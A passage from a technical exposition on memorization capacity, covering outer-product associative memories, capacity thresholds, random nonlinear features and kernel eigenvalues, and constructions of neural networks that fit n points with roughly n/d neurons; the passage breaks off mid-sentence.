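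Suppose we want to store n pairs, each made of a key vᵢ and a target uᵢ. Let all of these be independent Gaussian vectors, scaled to have length about 1. The outer product of u and v is the d by d matrix that turns any vector x into u⟨v, x⟩. Let W be the sum of the outer products of all the pairs. Multiplying W by a key gives

Wvᵢ = uᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (the sum of uⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ over all the other pairs j)

This is the sum rule with target vectors in place of the labels. Teuvo Kohonen studied the construction in 1972 under the name correlation matrix memory.

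*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses near-orthogonality to explain how small transformers learn. It proves that if the embeddings stay fixed, gradient descent on the usual training loss for language models produces a weighted sum of outer products, plus a remnant of the starting weights. Each outer product stores a pair of embeddings. Random embeddings in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so each pair can be read out with little interference from the others.

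They then trained two-layer transformers on sequences of characters in which some character pairs were specific to each sequence, so the network had to infer these pairs from the sequence itself. In a simplified version with 128-dimensional random embeddings, they checked each weight matrix by counting how many of its expected pairs it recalled correctly. The matrix that maps attended characters to predictions learned its pairs first, while the matrices that control attention were still random and learned theirs only afterward. The vocabulary had 65 characters, fewer than the 128 dimensions, so the experiment didn't test how many pairs such a matrix can hold.

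### How many pairs a matrix can hold

How large n can be depends on what counts as recall. The noise in Wvᵢ is a sum of n vectors, each with a coefficient of about 1/√d, so its length is about √(n/d), while the signal has length 1. If the output has to resemble the target uᵢ, n can't be much larger than d. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) reaches this conclusion for transformers with linear attention.

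A language model, however, only needs to pick the right target from a list, not reproduce it. Recall usually counts as correct if ⟨uⱼ, Wvᵢ⟩, the score of target j, is highest when j = i. The noise points in a random direction, so only about 1/√d of its length lies along any given target. The noise in each score is therefore about (√n)/d, which is small until n approaches d². Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the sum of outer products recalls every pair when d² exceeds n times a power of ln n. Nearly orthogonal embeddings can therefore store more pairs than exactly perpendicular ones, which allow only d pairs because there are at most d perpendicular directions.

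That result assumes that every key has a different target. If there are only two targets, u₁ and u₂, the choice between them for a key v depends on the sign of ⟨u₁ − u₂, Wv⟩, which is a linear classifier applied to v. By Cover's theorem, no matrix W can then store a random assignment of many more than 2d keys.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact constants. The correct score is about 1 and each score has noise of about √n/d, so a given wrong target beats the right one with probability of roughly exp(−d²/(4n)). There are about n² such comparisons, and the union bound keeps them all correct when

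d² > 8n ln n

The best possible matrix, chosen with full knowledge of the embeddings, needs only d² > 2n ln n. In dimension 1,000, the sum of outer products can hold about 13,000 pairs and the best possible matrix about 46,000. In dimension 10,000, the sum of outer products can hold about 900,000 pairs, while the sum rule with a single weight vector can handle about 750 randomly labelled points.

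The factor of four between the two constants comes from the noise in the correct scores. In the plain sum, the lowest correct score has to exceed the highest wrong one, and both fluctuate. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found that the optimal matrix lifts every correct score to nearly the same value, just above the expected largest of n random wrong scores. Only the fluctuations of the wrong scores then matter. The minimum-norm classifier improves on the sum rule in a similar way, by making all the distances equal.

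Barnfield and colleagues reach the better constant by adding a correction to the plain sum. They store all the pairs in most of the coordinates, then find the keys whose target doesn't score clearly higher than the others. Only a small minority of keys have this problem, so extra outer products in a reserved block of coordinates can boost them without adding much noise. To prove that no matrix does better, they add up the comparisons between right and wrong targets, with positive weights chosen so that the sum is zero. A matrix that scored the right target higher in every comparison would make the same sum positive, which is a contradiction. The proof that some labeling of d + 1 points has no separating hyperplane works the same way.

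Both thresholds are limits for very large d, and convergence to them is slow. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices that stored more pairs than the limiting formula allows, and attribute the gap to corrections that shrink only like 1/ln n. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of −3n ln ln n to the required d², which would raise the optimum in dimension 1,000 from about 46,000 to about 67,000 pairs.

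Giorlandino and colleagues also studied matrices of limited rank, which are products of two thinner matrices and need fewer parameters. In their decoupled model, where each key has its own independent set of wrong targets, halving the rank reduces the capacity by only about 8 percent.

### Settling for a shortlist

If the right target only has to be near the top of the list, the logarithm disappears and n can be a fixed fraction of d². Barnfield and colleagues analyse a test in which the correct score must beat the average of the top fraction r of the wrong scores. This guarantees that the correct target is itself within roughly the top fraction r. The largest ratio n/d² at which almost all keys pass is

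1 / ((1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ))

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and κ is the mean of the top fraction r of that distribution. This is Gardner's formula for a classifier with margin κ, with the d² entries of the matrix in place of the d weights. For r = 1 percent, κ is about 2.67 and the ratio is 0.12. A matrix in dimension 1,000 can therefore store about 123,000 pairs if a shortlist of the best 1 percent is good enough. When the shortlist shrinks to a single target, κ grows to about √(2 ln n) and the formula returns to d² = 2n ln n.

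### Unequal frequencies and learned embeddings

These counts assume that all pairs have equal weight. But facts differ greatly in how often they appear in training text, and a single step of gradient descent weights each pair by its frequency. Suppose the i-th most common pair has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and scale the scores so that the most common pair's own signal is 1. The i-th pair's own signal is then 1/i. Because the keys are only nearly perpendicular, every other key also gives the most common target a score of about 1/√d. In dimension 10,000, the most common target therefore starts to outscore the correct one beyond roughly the hundredth pair, although the matrix could hold hundreds of thousands of equally weighted pairs.

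Later training steps can correct this, since they put more weight on the pairs that the matrix still gets wrong. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), a paper on how the training algorithm affects the learning of facts, cites an analysis by Juno Kim and colleagues of both the first step and later ones, for Gaussian embeddings with power-law frequencies and more pairs than dimensions. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studies gradient training of a one-layer transformer on a finite sample, and finds that under certain conditions such training can reach the near-optimal capacity that Nichani and colleagues established.

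All of these results keep the embeddings random and fixed, but a language model learns its embeddings along with its other parameters. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that learned embeddings can reduce the required dimension to a logarithmic one, through a structure quite different from that of nearly orthogonal random vectors. The thresholds for random embeddings therefore show what near-orthogonality can achieve when the embeddings are not trained, and a trained model may need far fewer dimensions.

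## How nonlinear features make more than d points nearly orthogonal

A single weight vector can't fit every labeling of more than d points, because their Gram matrix is singular no matter how small the cosines between them are. The usual solution is to compute more than d numbers from each point, called its features, and look for a hyperplane that separates the feature vectors. The features have to be nonlinear, because linear features still span at most d dimensions.

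### Raising the cosines to a power

From here on, every point has length 1, so the inner product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them. Alon's rank argument replaces each point with its m-fold tensor power, the list of all dᵐ products of m of its coordinates. This raises every entry of the Gram matrix G to the m-th power.

The smallest useful case is three points in the plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2), with labels +1, +1 and −1. No line through the origin separates them. Squaring the entries of their Gram matrix gives 1 on the diagonal and 0, ½ and ½ off the diagonal. This matrix is invertible, and the coefficients that reproduce the labels are 3, 3 and −4. In the original coordinates, the classifier is x₁² + x₂² − 4x₁x₂, which equals 1, 1 and −1 at the three points.

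In high dimension, taking powers also brings back near-orthogonality. A cosine of order 1/√d shrinks to order d^(−m/2), while the diagonal stays at 1. The other entries in any row add up to at most nγᵐ in absolute value, so once nγᵐ is below ½, the matrix is diagonally dominant and all its eigenvalues lie between ½ and 3/2. The power this takes is

m ≥ ln(2n) / ln(1/γ)

which grows only logarithmically with n.

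For 100,000 points in dimension 1,000 with all absolute cosines at most 0.15, at least 99,000 eigenvalues of G are zero. The product nγᵐ is 1.14 for m = 6 and 0.17 for m = 7, so the seventh power is enough for any such set. Gaussian points with the same n and d have a slightly larger γ, typically about 0.20, and need m = 8 by the same test.

Like the sum rule, a test based on γ alone is pessimistic for random points. The last column below gives the actual sum of the off-diagonal entries in a row of the Gaussian set.

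| Power m | Different products of m coordinates | nγᵐ for γ = 0.15 | Typical row sum, Gaussian points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 500,500 | 2,250 | 100 |
| 3 | 167 million | 340 | 5 |
| 4 | 42 billion | 51 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.17 | 0.0001 |

For Gaussian points, diagonal dominance already holds at m = 4. Even m = 2 gives an invertible matrix, because each point has 500,500 different products of two coordinates, and the vectors of these products are linearly independent for 100,000 random points. The row sums of 100 at m = 2 come from squares, which are positive and can't cancel. Their average, 1/d, is the same for every pair, so it adds one large eigenvalue and has little other effect. When n is proportional to d, the entrywise square of G is the identity matrix plus 1/d in every entry, up to an error of order 1/√d. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*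 (2025) uses this to analyse deep networks.

### Random neurons compute a power series in the cosine

Computing 10²¹ products for each point is infeasible, but a layer of neurons with random weights gives nearly the same Gram matrix. The layer has k weight vectors w₁ to wₖ, drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, and the features of x are its k outputs ψ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), where ψ is the activation function. As k grows, the inner product of the feature vectors of two points x and z, divided by k, approaches the average of ψ(⟨w, x⟩)ψ(⟨w, z⟩) over a standard Gaussian w.

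The numbers s = ⟨w, x⟩ and t = ⟨w, z⟩ are both standard normal, and their correlation is the cosine ρ of x and z. The average is therefore a function of ρ alone. Hermite polynomials turn it into a power series. The first four are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = t, h₂ = (t² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (t³ − 3t)/√6

and in general √(i!) times the coefficient of λⁱ in exp(λt − λ²/2) is hᵢ(t). To find the average of hᵢ(s)hⱼ(t), multiply two of these exponentials and average over s and t:

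mean of exp(λs − λ²/2) · exp(μt − μ²/2) = exp(λμρ)

Every term on the right-hand side has equal powers of λ and μ, so comparing coefficients shows that the mean of hᵢ(s)hⱼ(t) is ρⁱ if i = j and 0 otherwise. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) lists this identity with a different scaling.

Almost any activation function is a sum of Hermite polynomials, ψ = a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, and averaging term by term gives

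K(ρ) = a₀² + a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + …

Bietti and Bach (2020) use it in this form in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*. An activation equal to hₘ alone gives exactly the m-th power of the inner product. Bubeck and colleagues build neurons of this kind for one of their memorizing networks, and prove that the eigenvalues of the resulting Gram matrix are all at least ½ when nγᵐ ≤ ½.

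The argument also works for other activations, despite the low powers, because every coefficient is a square and so can't be negative. The Schur product theorem states that the entrywise product of two Gram matrices has no negative eigenvalues. The proof uses the tensor construction again. If the two matrices are the Gram matrices of vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, their entrywise product is the Gram matrix of the vectors that list all products of a coordinate of uᵢ with a coordinate of vᵢ. So each entrywise power of G contributes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and adding such a matrix can't lower the smallest eigenvalue of the total.

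We can therefore drop all powers below m. Let T be the sum of aᵢ² over i ≥ m. The remaining matrix has T on its diagonal and entries of size at most γᵐT elsewhere, so when nγᵐ ≤ ½, the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix is at least T/2.

This argument needs the activation to put some weight on high powers, and a polynomial has no powers above its degree. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, note that with ψ(t) = t^q the feature matrix has rank at most the binomial coefficient (d + q − 1 choose q), however many neurons the layer has. For q = 2 and d = 1,000, this bound is the 500,500 in the table. They also consider activations for which multiplying the input by any c > 0 multiplies the output by c^k, for a fixed whole number k. These include the threshold and ReLU functions, and the paper shows that only the pure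 powers t^q among them have such a limit.

However, the low powers change the angles between points. Threshold neurons without an offset fire on half of all inputs, so the outputs for two perpendicular points have an average product of ¼ and an average square of ½. Their cosine is ½, which is an angle of only 60 degrees. A layer of random neurons therefore doesn't necessarily make the outputs nearly perpendicular. The new Gram matrix is the sum of a part close to a multiple of the identity and a part that can only increase the eigenvalues.

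### ReLU neurons and the arcsine formula

For ReLU networks, the gradients of the neurons' outputs with respect to their weights matter more as features than the outputs themselves. A neuron's gradient at x is x if the neuron is active there (that is, ⟨w, x⟩ > 0) and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has d weights, so k neurons supply kd gradient features instead of k. In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the Gram matrix of such gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, which governs how very wide networks respond to small changes in their weights.

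The average inner product of two gradients is ρ times the probability that the neuron is active at both x and z. Only the direction of w within the plane of x and z affects this. Each point is active for half of all directions, and if the angle between the points is θ, the two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ out of 2π. Since θ = π/2 − arcsin ρ,

P(both active) = ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This probability is ½ for identical points, ¼ for perpendicular points and 0 for opposite ones. Bubeck and colleagues give it as (2/π)(¼ + arcsin ρ), which can't be right because it equals 1.16 for identical points. Correcting it lowers the constant in their eigenvalue bound from 1/10 to roughly 1/16 but doesn't change the dependence on n and γ.

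The arcsine has the series ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …, with only positive coefficients. The kernel is then

ρ/4 + (1/(2π)) · (ρ² + ρ⁴/6 + 3ρ⁶/40 + …)

For the 100,000 points with γ = 0.15, keep the powers from 8 upwards. They contribute 0.052 to each diagonal entry and very little elsewhere, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.05, a tenth of the diagonal entry ½. In general, the coefficients fall so slowly that the bound is about

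(1/16) · √(ln(1/γ) / ln(2n))

The square root comes from the kink in ReLU. A smoother activation puts less weight on high powers, so its tail T is smaller.

For random points, we can replace the bound with an exact limit. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2020) study points drawn uniformly from a sphere, with n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) and not too close to either end. They prove that all powers of the cosine above ℓ together act like a multiple of the identity, and that the smallest eigenvalue converges to the sum of their coefficients. For ReLU neurons, this sum is ¼ when n is well below d². When n is between d² and d³, the ρ² term drops out of the sum, which lowers the limit to ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09.

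### Neurons that rarely fire

*Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations* (Vershynin, 2020) instead makes the outputs themselves nearly perpendicular. Each neuron has a high threshold b and fires only if ⟨w, x⟩ > b, which happens with probability p. If a neuron's firing on one input were independent of its firing on another, about kp² of k neurons would fire on both inputs, and each output vector would have squared length about kp. The cosine between the two output vectors would then be about p, which is small when neurons rarely fire.

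Perpendicular inputs do behave this way. For inputs that are merely some distance δ apart, the firings are correlated, but the correlation fades as b grows. If both ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨w, z⟩ exceed b, so does the inner product of w with the midpoint of x and z. The midpoint is shorter than 1, so the neuron reaches b less often there. Working this out with the tail of the normal distribution, Vershynin bounds the cosine of the outputs by

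2exp(−b²δ²/8)

once b is larger than some constant. The table gives the cosines of the outputs for a very wide layer. An angle of 60 degrees corresponds to δ = 1.

| Threshold b | Firing probability p | Output cosine, perpendicular inputs | Output cosine, inputs 60° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.0013 | 0.06 |

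The width of the layer limits how high the threshold can go. With 1,000 neurons and b = 3, only one or two neurons fire for a typical input, so the result depends mostly on chance. Vershynin sets p to about 1/√k, so that about √k neurons fire, which makes b about √(ln k). At that threshold the bound above is k^(−δ²/8), up to a constant, which is far larger than the 1/√k typical of random vectors in k dimensions.

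Vershynin therefore uses two layers of k neurons each. If the points are at least about √(ln ln k / ln k) apart, the first layer reduces all the cosines between them to order 1/ln k. For two inputs this close to perpendicular, the probability that a neuron fires for both is at most a constant times p², the probability if the firings were independent. The second layer can then reduce the cosines to about 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, for a number of points exponential in a small power of k. Vershynin left open whether a single layer could do the same.

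With threshold neurons, the points must be separated to some degree. If all the points lie on one line, each neuron changes its output at most once along it, so k neurons divide the line into at most k + 1 pieces. Two points in the same piece get identical features, so no later layer can distinguish them.

### How many random neurons are enough

The power series describes infinitely many neurons. With k neurons, each point has only k outputs, so the n × n Gram matrix is singular whenever k < n. The remaining question is how much larger than n the width must be.

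*Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps* (Drago, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) considers threshold neurons with Gaussian weights and no offset, on inputs with pairwise angles of at least θ. It proves that the features become linearly independent with high probability once the layer is wide enough. In general dimension, the width the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of points.

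Becchetti and colleagues, whose first author also worked on that paper, brought the threshold down to a linear one. Suppose that all pairwise angles lie between θ and π − θ. Then the features have full rank with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

k ≥ (8π/θ) · max(n, 4 ln(1/δ))

The dimension d doesn't appear in the result, which holds for threshold, sign and ReLU neurons. For the 100,000 points with γ = 0.15, it requires about 1.8 million neurons, compared with a minimum of 100,000.

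The proof adds neurons one at a time. If the rank is still below n, there are coefficients c₁ to cₙ, not all zero, for which the sum c₁ψ(⟨w, x₁⟩) + … + cₙψ(⟨w, xₙ⟩) is zero for every neuron w so far. A new neuron raises the rank if it makes this sum nonzero. For sign neurons, the sum changes only when w crosses one of the hyperplanes ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = 0 with cᵢ ≠ 0. Crossing just one of them changes the sum by 2cᵢ, so the sum can't be zero on both sides.

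Suppose we perturb a Gaussian vector w slightly, in a way that leaves its distribution unchanged. For a suitable perturbation size, there is a probability of at least θ/(2π) that exactly one of these hyperplanes separates the original and perturbed vectors. In that case, at least one of the two vectors makes the sum nonzero. Since both have the same distribution, a new random neuron makes the sum nonzero with probability at least θ/(4π).

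The factor 1/θ is unavoidable when points may lie close together. A random sign neuron gives two points at angle θ the same output with probability 1 − θ/π. If the points are one degree apart, about 830 neurons are needed for a 99 percent chance that at least one gives them different outputs.

Full rank guarantees that a hyperplane can fit any labels, but its margin may be tiny. The smallest eigenvalue λ of the Gram matrix gives a lower bound on the margin. For labels of ±1, the minimum-norm classifier has squared length at most n/λ, so its margin is at least √(λ/n). For sign neurons, Becchetti and colleagues show that λ is at least a constant times kθ/√(ln n) once k exceeds n/θ by logarithmic factors. Every list of k signs has length √k, so the margin relative to that length is at least of order 1/√n, as for perpendicular points, times a factor that depends on θ and shrinks only like (ln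 n)^(−1/4).

Gradient features need far fewer neurons, since each neuron supplies d of them. Montanari and Zhong proved that their limit for the smallest eigenvalue holds once kd is larger than n times a power of log n. In their simulations with ReLU neurons and d = 20, the matrix abruptly stopped being singular as kd/n passed 1, which suggests that the logarithmic factor is an artifact of the proof.

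In deeper networks, even fewer neurons can be enough. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, consider the k₁k₂ weights between the last two hidden layers, which have k₁ and k₂ neurons. The gradient with respect to these weights is the tensor product of two vectors, one holding the outputs of the first of these layers and the other the sensitivity of the network's final output to the inputs of the second. The Gram matrix of these gradients across the data points is therefore an entrywise product of two lower-rank Gram matrices, as in the square of G. They prove that the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is at least of order k₁k₂ when k₁k₂ exceeds n ln⁸n. Up to logarithmic factors, the network needs only about √n neurons in total.

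By contrast, an earlier bound by Quynh Nguyen and colleagues for deep ReLU networks requires a layer of at least order n ln n neurons, according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026). The bound relies on the outputs of a single layer having full rank, which is impossible with fewer than n neurons.

The theorem of Bombari and colleagues covers Gaussian inputs and many others, but it assumes a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and layers that never widen by more than a constant factor. It also describes only growth rates, and since ln⁸n is about 190 million for 50,000 points, it gives no usable width. More encouragingly, in their experiment on three-layer sigmoid networks with d neurons in each hidden layer and 1,000 to 3,000 Gaussian inputs, the smallest eigenvalue grew in proportion to d², as the theorem predicts.

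## Networks that fit n points with about n/d neurons

A linear classifier on top of a layer of random neurons needs at least n neurons to fit any real labels for n points, because each neuron contributes only one adjustable number. If the neurons' own weights can depend on the data, each neuron contributes about d adjustable numbers. For 100,000 points in dimension 1,000, this lowers the number of neurons needed from 100,000 to about 100.

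### Counting weights against labels

Fitting n real labels exactly means solving n equations. Only d + 1 of a ReLU neuron's d + 2 parameters count, because doubling the weights and offset while halving the multiplier changes nothing. If a network has fewer than n such parameters in total, the lists of outputs it can produce have zero volume among all lists of n real numbers, and almost every list of labels is out of reach. A two-layer network therefore needs

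k ≥ n/(d + 1)

neurons, which is 100 in the example.

Labels of 0 and 1 are easier to fit, since n points have only 2ⁿ such labelings. Eric Baum used Cover's counting theorem in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) to prove that fitting every such labeling takes at least n/log₂ n weights. In the example, that is about 6,000 weights, the number in about six neurons.

Some sets of points need about n/d threshold neurons even for labels of 0 and 1. One example is n points on the curve (t, t², …, t^d) whose labels alternate as t increases. Along this curve, ⟨w, x⟩ + b is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so it changes sign at most d times. A first layer of k neurons therefore changes its output at most kd times, while the label changes n − 1 times, so k is at least (n − 1)/d.

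### Baum's construction

Baum also showed that about n/d threshold neurons are enough for any points in general position. Suppose that at most half of the points have label 1. Bubeck and colleagues present the construction in this form:

1. Choose d points with label 1. Some hyperplane ⟨u, x⟩ = b passes through all of them, and by general position it contains no other point.
2. Choose a positive number τ that is smaller than |⟨u, x⟩ − b| at every other point. The thin slab between ⟨u, x⟩ = b − τ and ⟨u, x⟩ = b + τ then contains the d chosen points and nothing else.
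3. Build the slab from two threshold neurons. One fires where ⟨u, x⟩ ≥ b − τ and the other where ⟨u, x⟩ ≥ b + τ. The first output minus the second is 1 inside the slab and 0 outside.
4. Do the same for the next d points with label 1 until none remain, and add up the slabs.

Every point with label 1 lies in exactly one slab, so the sum is 1 there and 0 at every other point. If at most n/2 points have label 1, this takes about n/d neurons. If label 0 is rarer, the slabs cover the points with label 0 instead, and the network subtracts the sum from a constant 1, supplied by one extra neuron that always fires.

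For example, let the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the plane have label 1, and let (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 0. No line separates the two labels. The line x₁ − x₂ = 0 passes through the first two points, and x₁ − x₂ is 1 or −1 at the others, so τ = ½ works. One neuron fires where x₁ − x₂ ≥ −½ and the other where x₁ − x₂ ≥ ½. The first neuron's output minus the second's is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so n/d = 2 neurons are enough.

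For 100,000 points in dimension 1,000, half with each label, the construction uses 50 slabs and 100 neurons. A single hyperplane can separate only about 2,000 points in this dimension when the labels are random.

### Any real labels with four times as many neurons

The slabs above can only output 0 or 1. Bubeck and colleagues replace them with slabs that carry a linear function, using pairs of ReLU neurons with almost identical weights:

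[ψ(⟨u + δv, x⟩ − b) − ψ(⟨u, x⟩ − b)] / δ

Here ψ is the ReLU function and δ is a small positive number. Where ⟨u, x⟩ is above b, both neurons are active and the expression equals the linear function ⟨v, x⟩. Where ⟨u, x⟩ is below b, both neurons output 0. This holds at every training point as long as δ is small enough that changing u to u + δv doesn't move the hyperplane ⟨u, x⟩ = b across any of them.

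Now take a pair with offset b − τ and subtract a pair with offset b + τ. The result is ⟨v, x⟩ inside the slab and 0 outside, at a cost of four neurons. The slab can hold any d points, whatever their labels. Fitting them means choosing v so that ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ for each of the d points, which is d equations in d unknowns. A solution exists if the points are linearly independent. (Points in general position can fail this test when their hyperplane passes through the origin, but then adjusting the offset along with the weights gives one more unknown and solves the problem.)

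The whole set needs ⌈n/d⌉ slabs and 4⌈n/d⌉ neurons, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 400 neurons in the example, four times the minimum given by counting parameters.

Neither construction uses near-orthogonality, so a hundred thousand points in general position need no more neurons when they lie within a tenth of a degree of one another than when they are Gaussian.

### The price of thin slabs

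These networks fit the points only because their weights are extremely finely tuned. Take 100,000 standard Gaussian points in dimension 1,000, which have length about 32, and a hyperplane ⟨u, x⟩ = b through 1,000 of them, where u has length 1. At the other 99,000 points, ⟨u, x⟩ is standard normal, and b is close to 0, so the nearest of these points is only about 1/n, or 0.00001, from the hyperplane. The slab has to be thinner than that distance. Rounding the coordinates to 16-bit numbers, which carry about three significant digits, would move points into and out of slabs.

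Bubeck and colleagues measure this fragility by the total weight of a network, which is the sum over all neurons of

|a| · √(‖w‖² + b²)

where w, b and a are the neuron's weights, offset and multiplier. If the input of a ReLU network moves by some distance, the output changes by at most the total weight times that distance. Peter Bartlett found in 1998 that total weight is also a better guide than the number of neurons to how a network performs on new data.

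No network can fit random labels with a very small total weight. Suppose the n points have length 1 and coin-flip labels of ±1, and define a function's correlation with the labels as the sum over all points of label times output. A network with total squared error at most n/2 has a correlation of at least n/4. Its output is a sum of neurons, so if its total weight is W, at least one neuron, scaled to weight 1, has a correlation of at least n/(4W) in absolute value.

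But a single neuron can't correlate well with coin-flip labels. For a linear function of weight 1 without an offset, the best possible correlation is the length of the sum rule's weight vector, which is about √n. Adding an offset and the ReLU raises this by at most a constant factor, so W is at least of order √n.

The slab network has a very large total weight because its neurons contain the factor 1/δ, and δ has to be tiny. On random points of length 1, Bubeck and colleagues find that this weight is at least of order n²/√d, which is more than n times the lower bound when n > d. Near-orthogonality makes networks with much smaller total weight possible.

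### Fitting the labels a little at a time

Both of their lighter networks grow by boosting, a method that adds small predictors one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Write y for the list of labels and f for the list of outputs of a small network on the training points. Suppose that for every list of labels there is a small network, always of the same size, with

⟨y, f⟩ ≥ α‖y‖² and ‖f‖² ≤ β‖y‖²

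for some positive constants α and β. So its outputs correlate with the labels and aren't too large. Multiply this network by η = α/β. The squared error that remains is

‖y − ηf‖² = ‖y‖² − 2η⟨y, f⟩ + η²‖f‖² ≤ (1 − α²/β)‖y‖²

Each later round repeats this step with the remaining errors as the new labels. Every round shrinks the squared error by the same factor, so (β/α²) ln(1/ε) rounds bring it below ε‖y‖². For labels of ±1, every sign is correct once ε is below 1/n, so 100,000 points need ln(1/ε) of about 11.5.

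After the first round, the "labels" are errors that depend on the points and on the neurons already in place. The argument therefore needs a small network that works for arbitrary labels, not just independent random ones, and near-orthogonality helps to provide it.

### The tangent-kernel network

The first network requires what Bubeck and colleagues call generic data. Every point must have length at least 1, and the cosine between any two points must be at most γ in absolute value. The points must also be spread evenly over all directions, meaning that for any unit vector v, the average of ⟨v, xᵢ⟩² over the points is at most ω/d. For points of length 1, ω = 1 would be a perfectly even spread. Random points on the unit sphere meet these conditions with γ of order √(ln n/d) and constant ω, as long as n is at least of order d. For 100,000 such points in dimension 1,000, ω is about 1.2.

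Each small network is one of the ReLU pairs from before, without an offset. Its main weight vector u is a standard Gaussian vector, drawn without looking at the data. Only the correction v depends on the points:

v = the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the points with ⟨u, xᵢ⟩ > 0

This is the sum rule applied to the half of the points where the neuron is active. The pair outputs ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ at those points and 0 at the rest, so its correlation with the labels is

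the sum of yᵢ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ over the active points = ⟨v, v⟩ = ‖v‖²

which is never negative, whatever the labels are. Averaged over u, it is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel Gram matrix times ‖y‖². By the earlier bound, that eigenvalue is at least a constant times √(ln(1/γ)/ln(2n)).

Because of the even spread, the squares of the outputs add up to at most (ωn/d)‖v‖². Adding the pair, scaled by d/(ωn), then lowers the squared error by at least (d/(ωn))‖v‖². Each pair therefore removes a share of order d/n of the error on average, up to a logarithmic factor, and about (n/d) ln(1/ε) pairs are enough.

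The bound in the theorem also contains the factor ln(2n)/ln(1/γ), which is about 8 for 100,000 Gaussian points with γ = 0.2. If two of the points are 2.6 degrees apart, γ is 0.999 and the factor is about 12,000, while Baum's count stays the same. So the tangent-kernel network doesn't need carefully placed hyperplanes, but it needs the points to be well separated in angle.

Its total weight is lower than the slab network's but still large, at least of order n√n on random data, again because δ must be small. Tilting u to u + δv must not move the hyperplane across any point, and with n points, one is always very close to it.

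### The harmonic network

Removing δ altogether requires a different trick, which is the main contribution of Bubeck and colleagues. The activation t³ is enough to show it. Let p = ⟨w, x⟩ and q = ⟨v, x⟩, where w is a random weight vector and v a correction to it. The useful part of (p + q)³ is 3p²q, which is linear in v, just like the output of the tangent-kernel pair. The other terms are a nuisance. Multiplying v by a random sign a = ±1 and dividing the output by a removes some of them on average:

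average of (p + aq)³/a = 3p²q + q³

The term q³ survives, and the only way to suppress it is to make v small, which brings back the large weights.

If a is instead a random complex number of absolute value 1, every power of a except the zeroth averages to zero, so the average of (p + aq)³/a is exactly 3p²q, however large v is. The same cancellation works for any polynomial.

ReLU has no suitable extension to complex numbers, so Bubeck and colleagues first use an activation whose derivative is a Hermite polynomial. The Gram matrix that governs the correlation is the m-th entrywise power of the inputs' Gram matrix, which is diagonally dominant once m is large enough. They then convert the result back to ReLU by writing a polynomial in p and q as a sum of polynomials that each depend on a single direction. Each of these is a smooth function of one variable, and such a function is a mixture of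 ReLU functions with different offsets. Drawing one ReLU neuron at random from the mixture gives the right correlation on average, and the neuron's weights stay moderate.

On random points, when n is at most a fixed power of d, this network needs about n/d neurons and has a total weight of about √n, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. This total weight matches the lower bound up to the same factors, but the network gives up accuracy to achieve it.

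The network can miss some points completely. The construction drops a point when its squared error exceeds nγ². Since the squared errors add up to at most n, it drops at most 1/γ² points, or 25 of the 100,000 when γ is 0.2. The squared errors on the remaining points add up to at most εn, but the number of neurons grows like 1/ε rather than ln(1/ε). Getting 99 percent of the signs right takes a constant factor more neurons, but getting all of them right this way would take about n times as many, which is more than one neuron per point.

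The logarithmic factor in the bound, (ln n)^(m² + m), is also enormous. For 100,000 points with γ = 0.2, the argument requires m = 10, and the factor has more than a hundred digits. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows when m is fixed, but it gives no usable width for this many points.

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The total weights are for random points of length 1, and the last column gives their values for n = 100,000 and d = 1,000.

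| Network | Neurons | How well it fits | Total weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs of ReLU neurons | n/d | exactly | at least n²/√d | 300 million |
| Tangent kernel | (n/d) ln(1/ε) | squared error ε‖y‖² | at least n√n | 30 million |
| Harmonic | n/(dε) | squared error ε‖y‖², except at up to 1/γ² points | √n/ε | 300/ε |
| Lower bound on total weight | any number | squared error ½‖y‖² | √n | 300 |

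### Random signs and batches of points

Vershynin uses near-orthogonality more directly, with threshold neurons and labels of 0 and 1. The starting point is the sum rule's weakness against adversarial labels. Vershynin's remedy is to flip coins after the adversary has chosen the labels. The weight vector is

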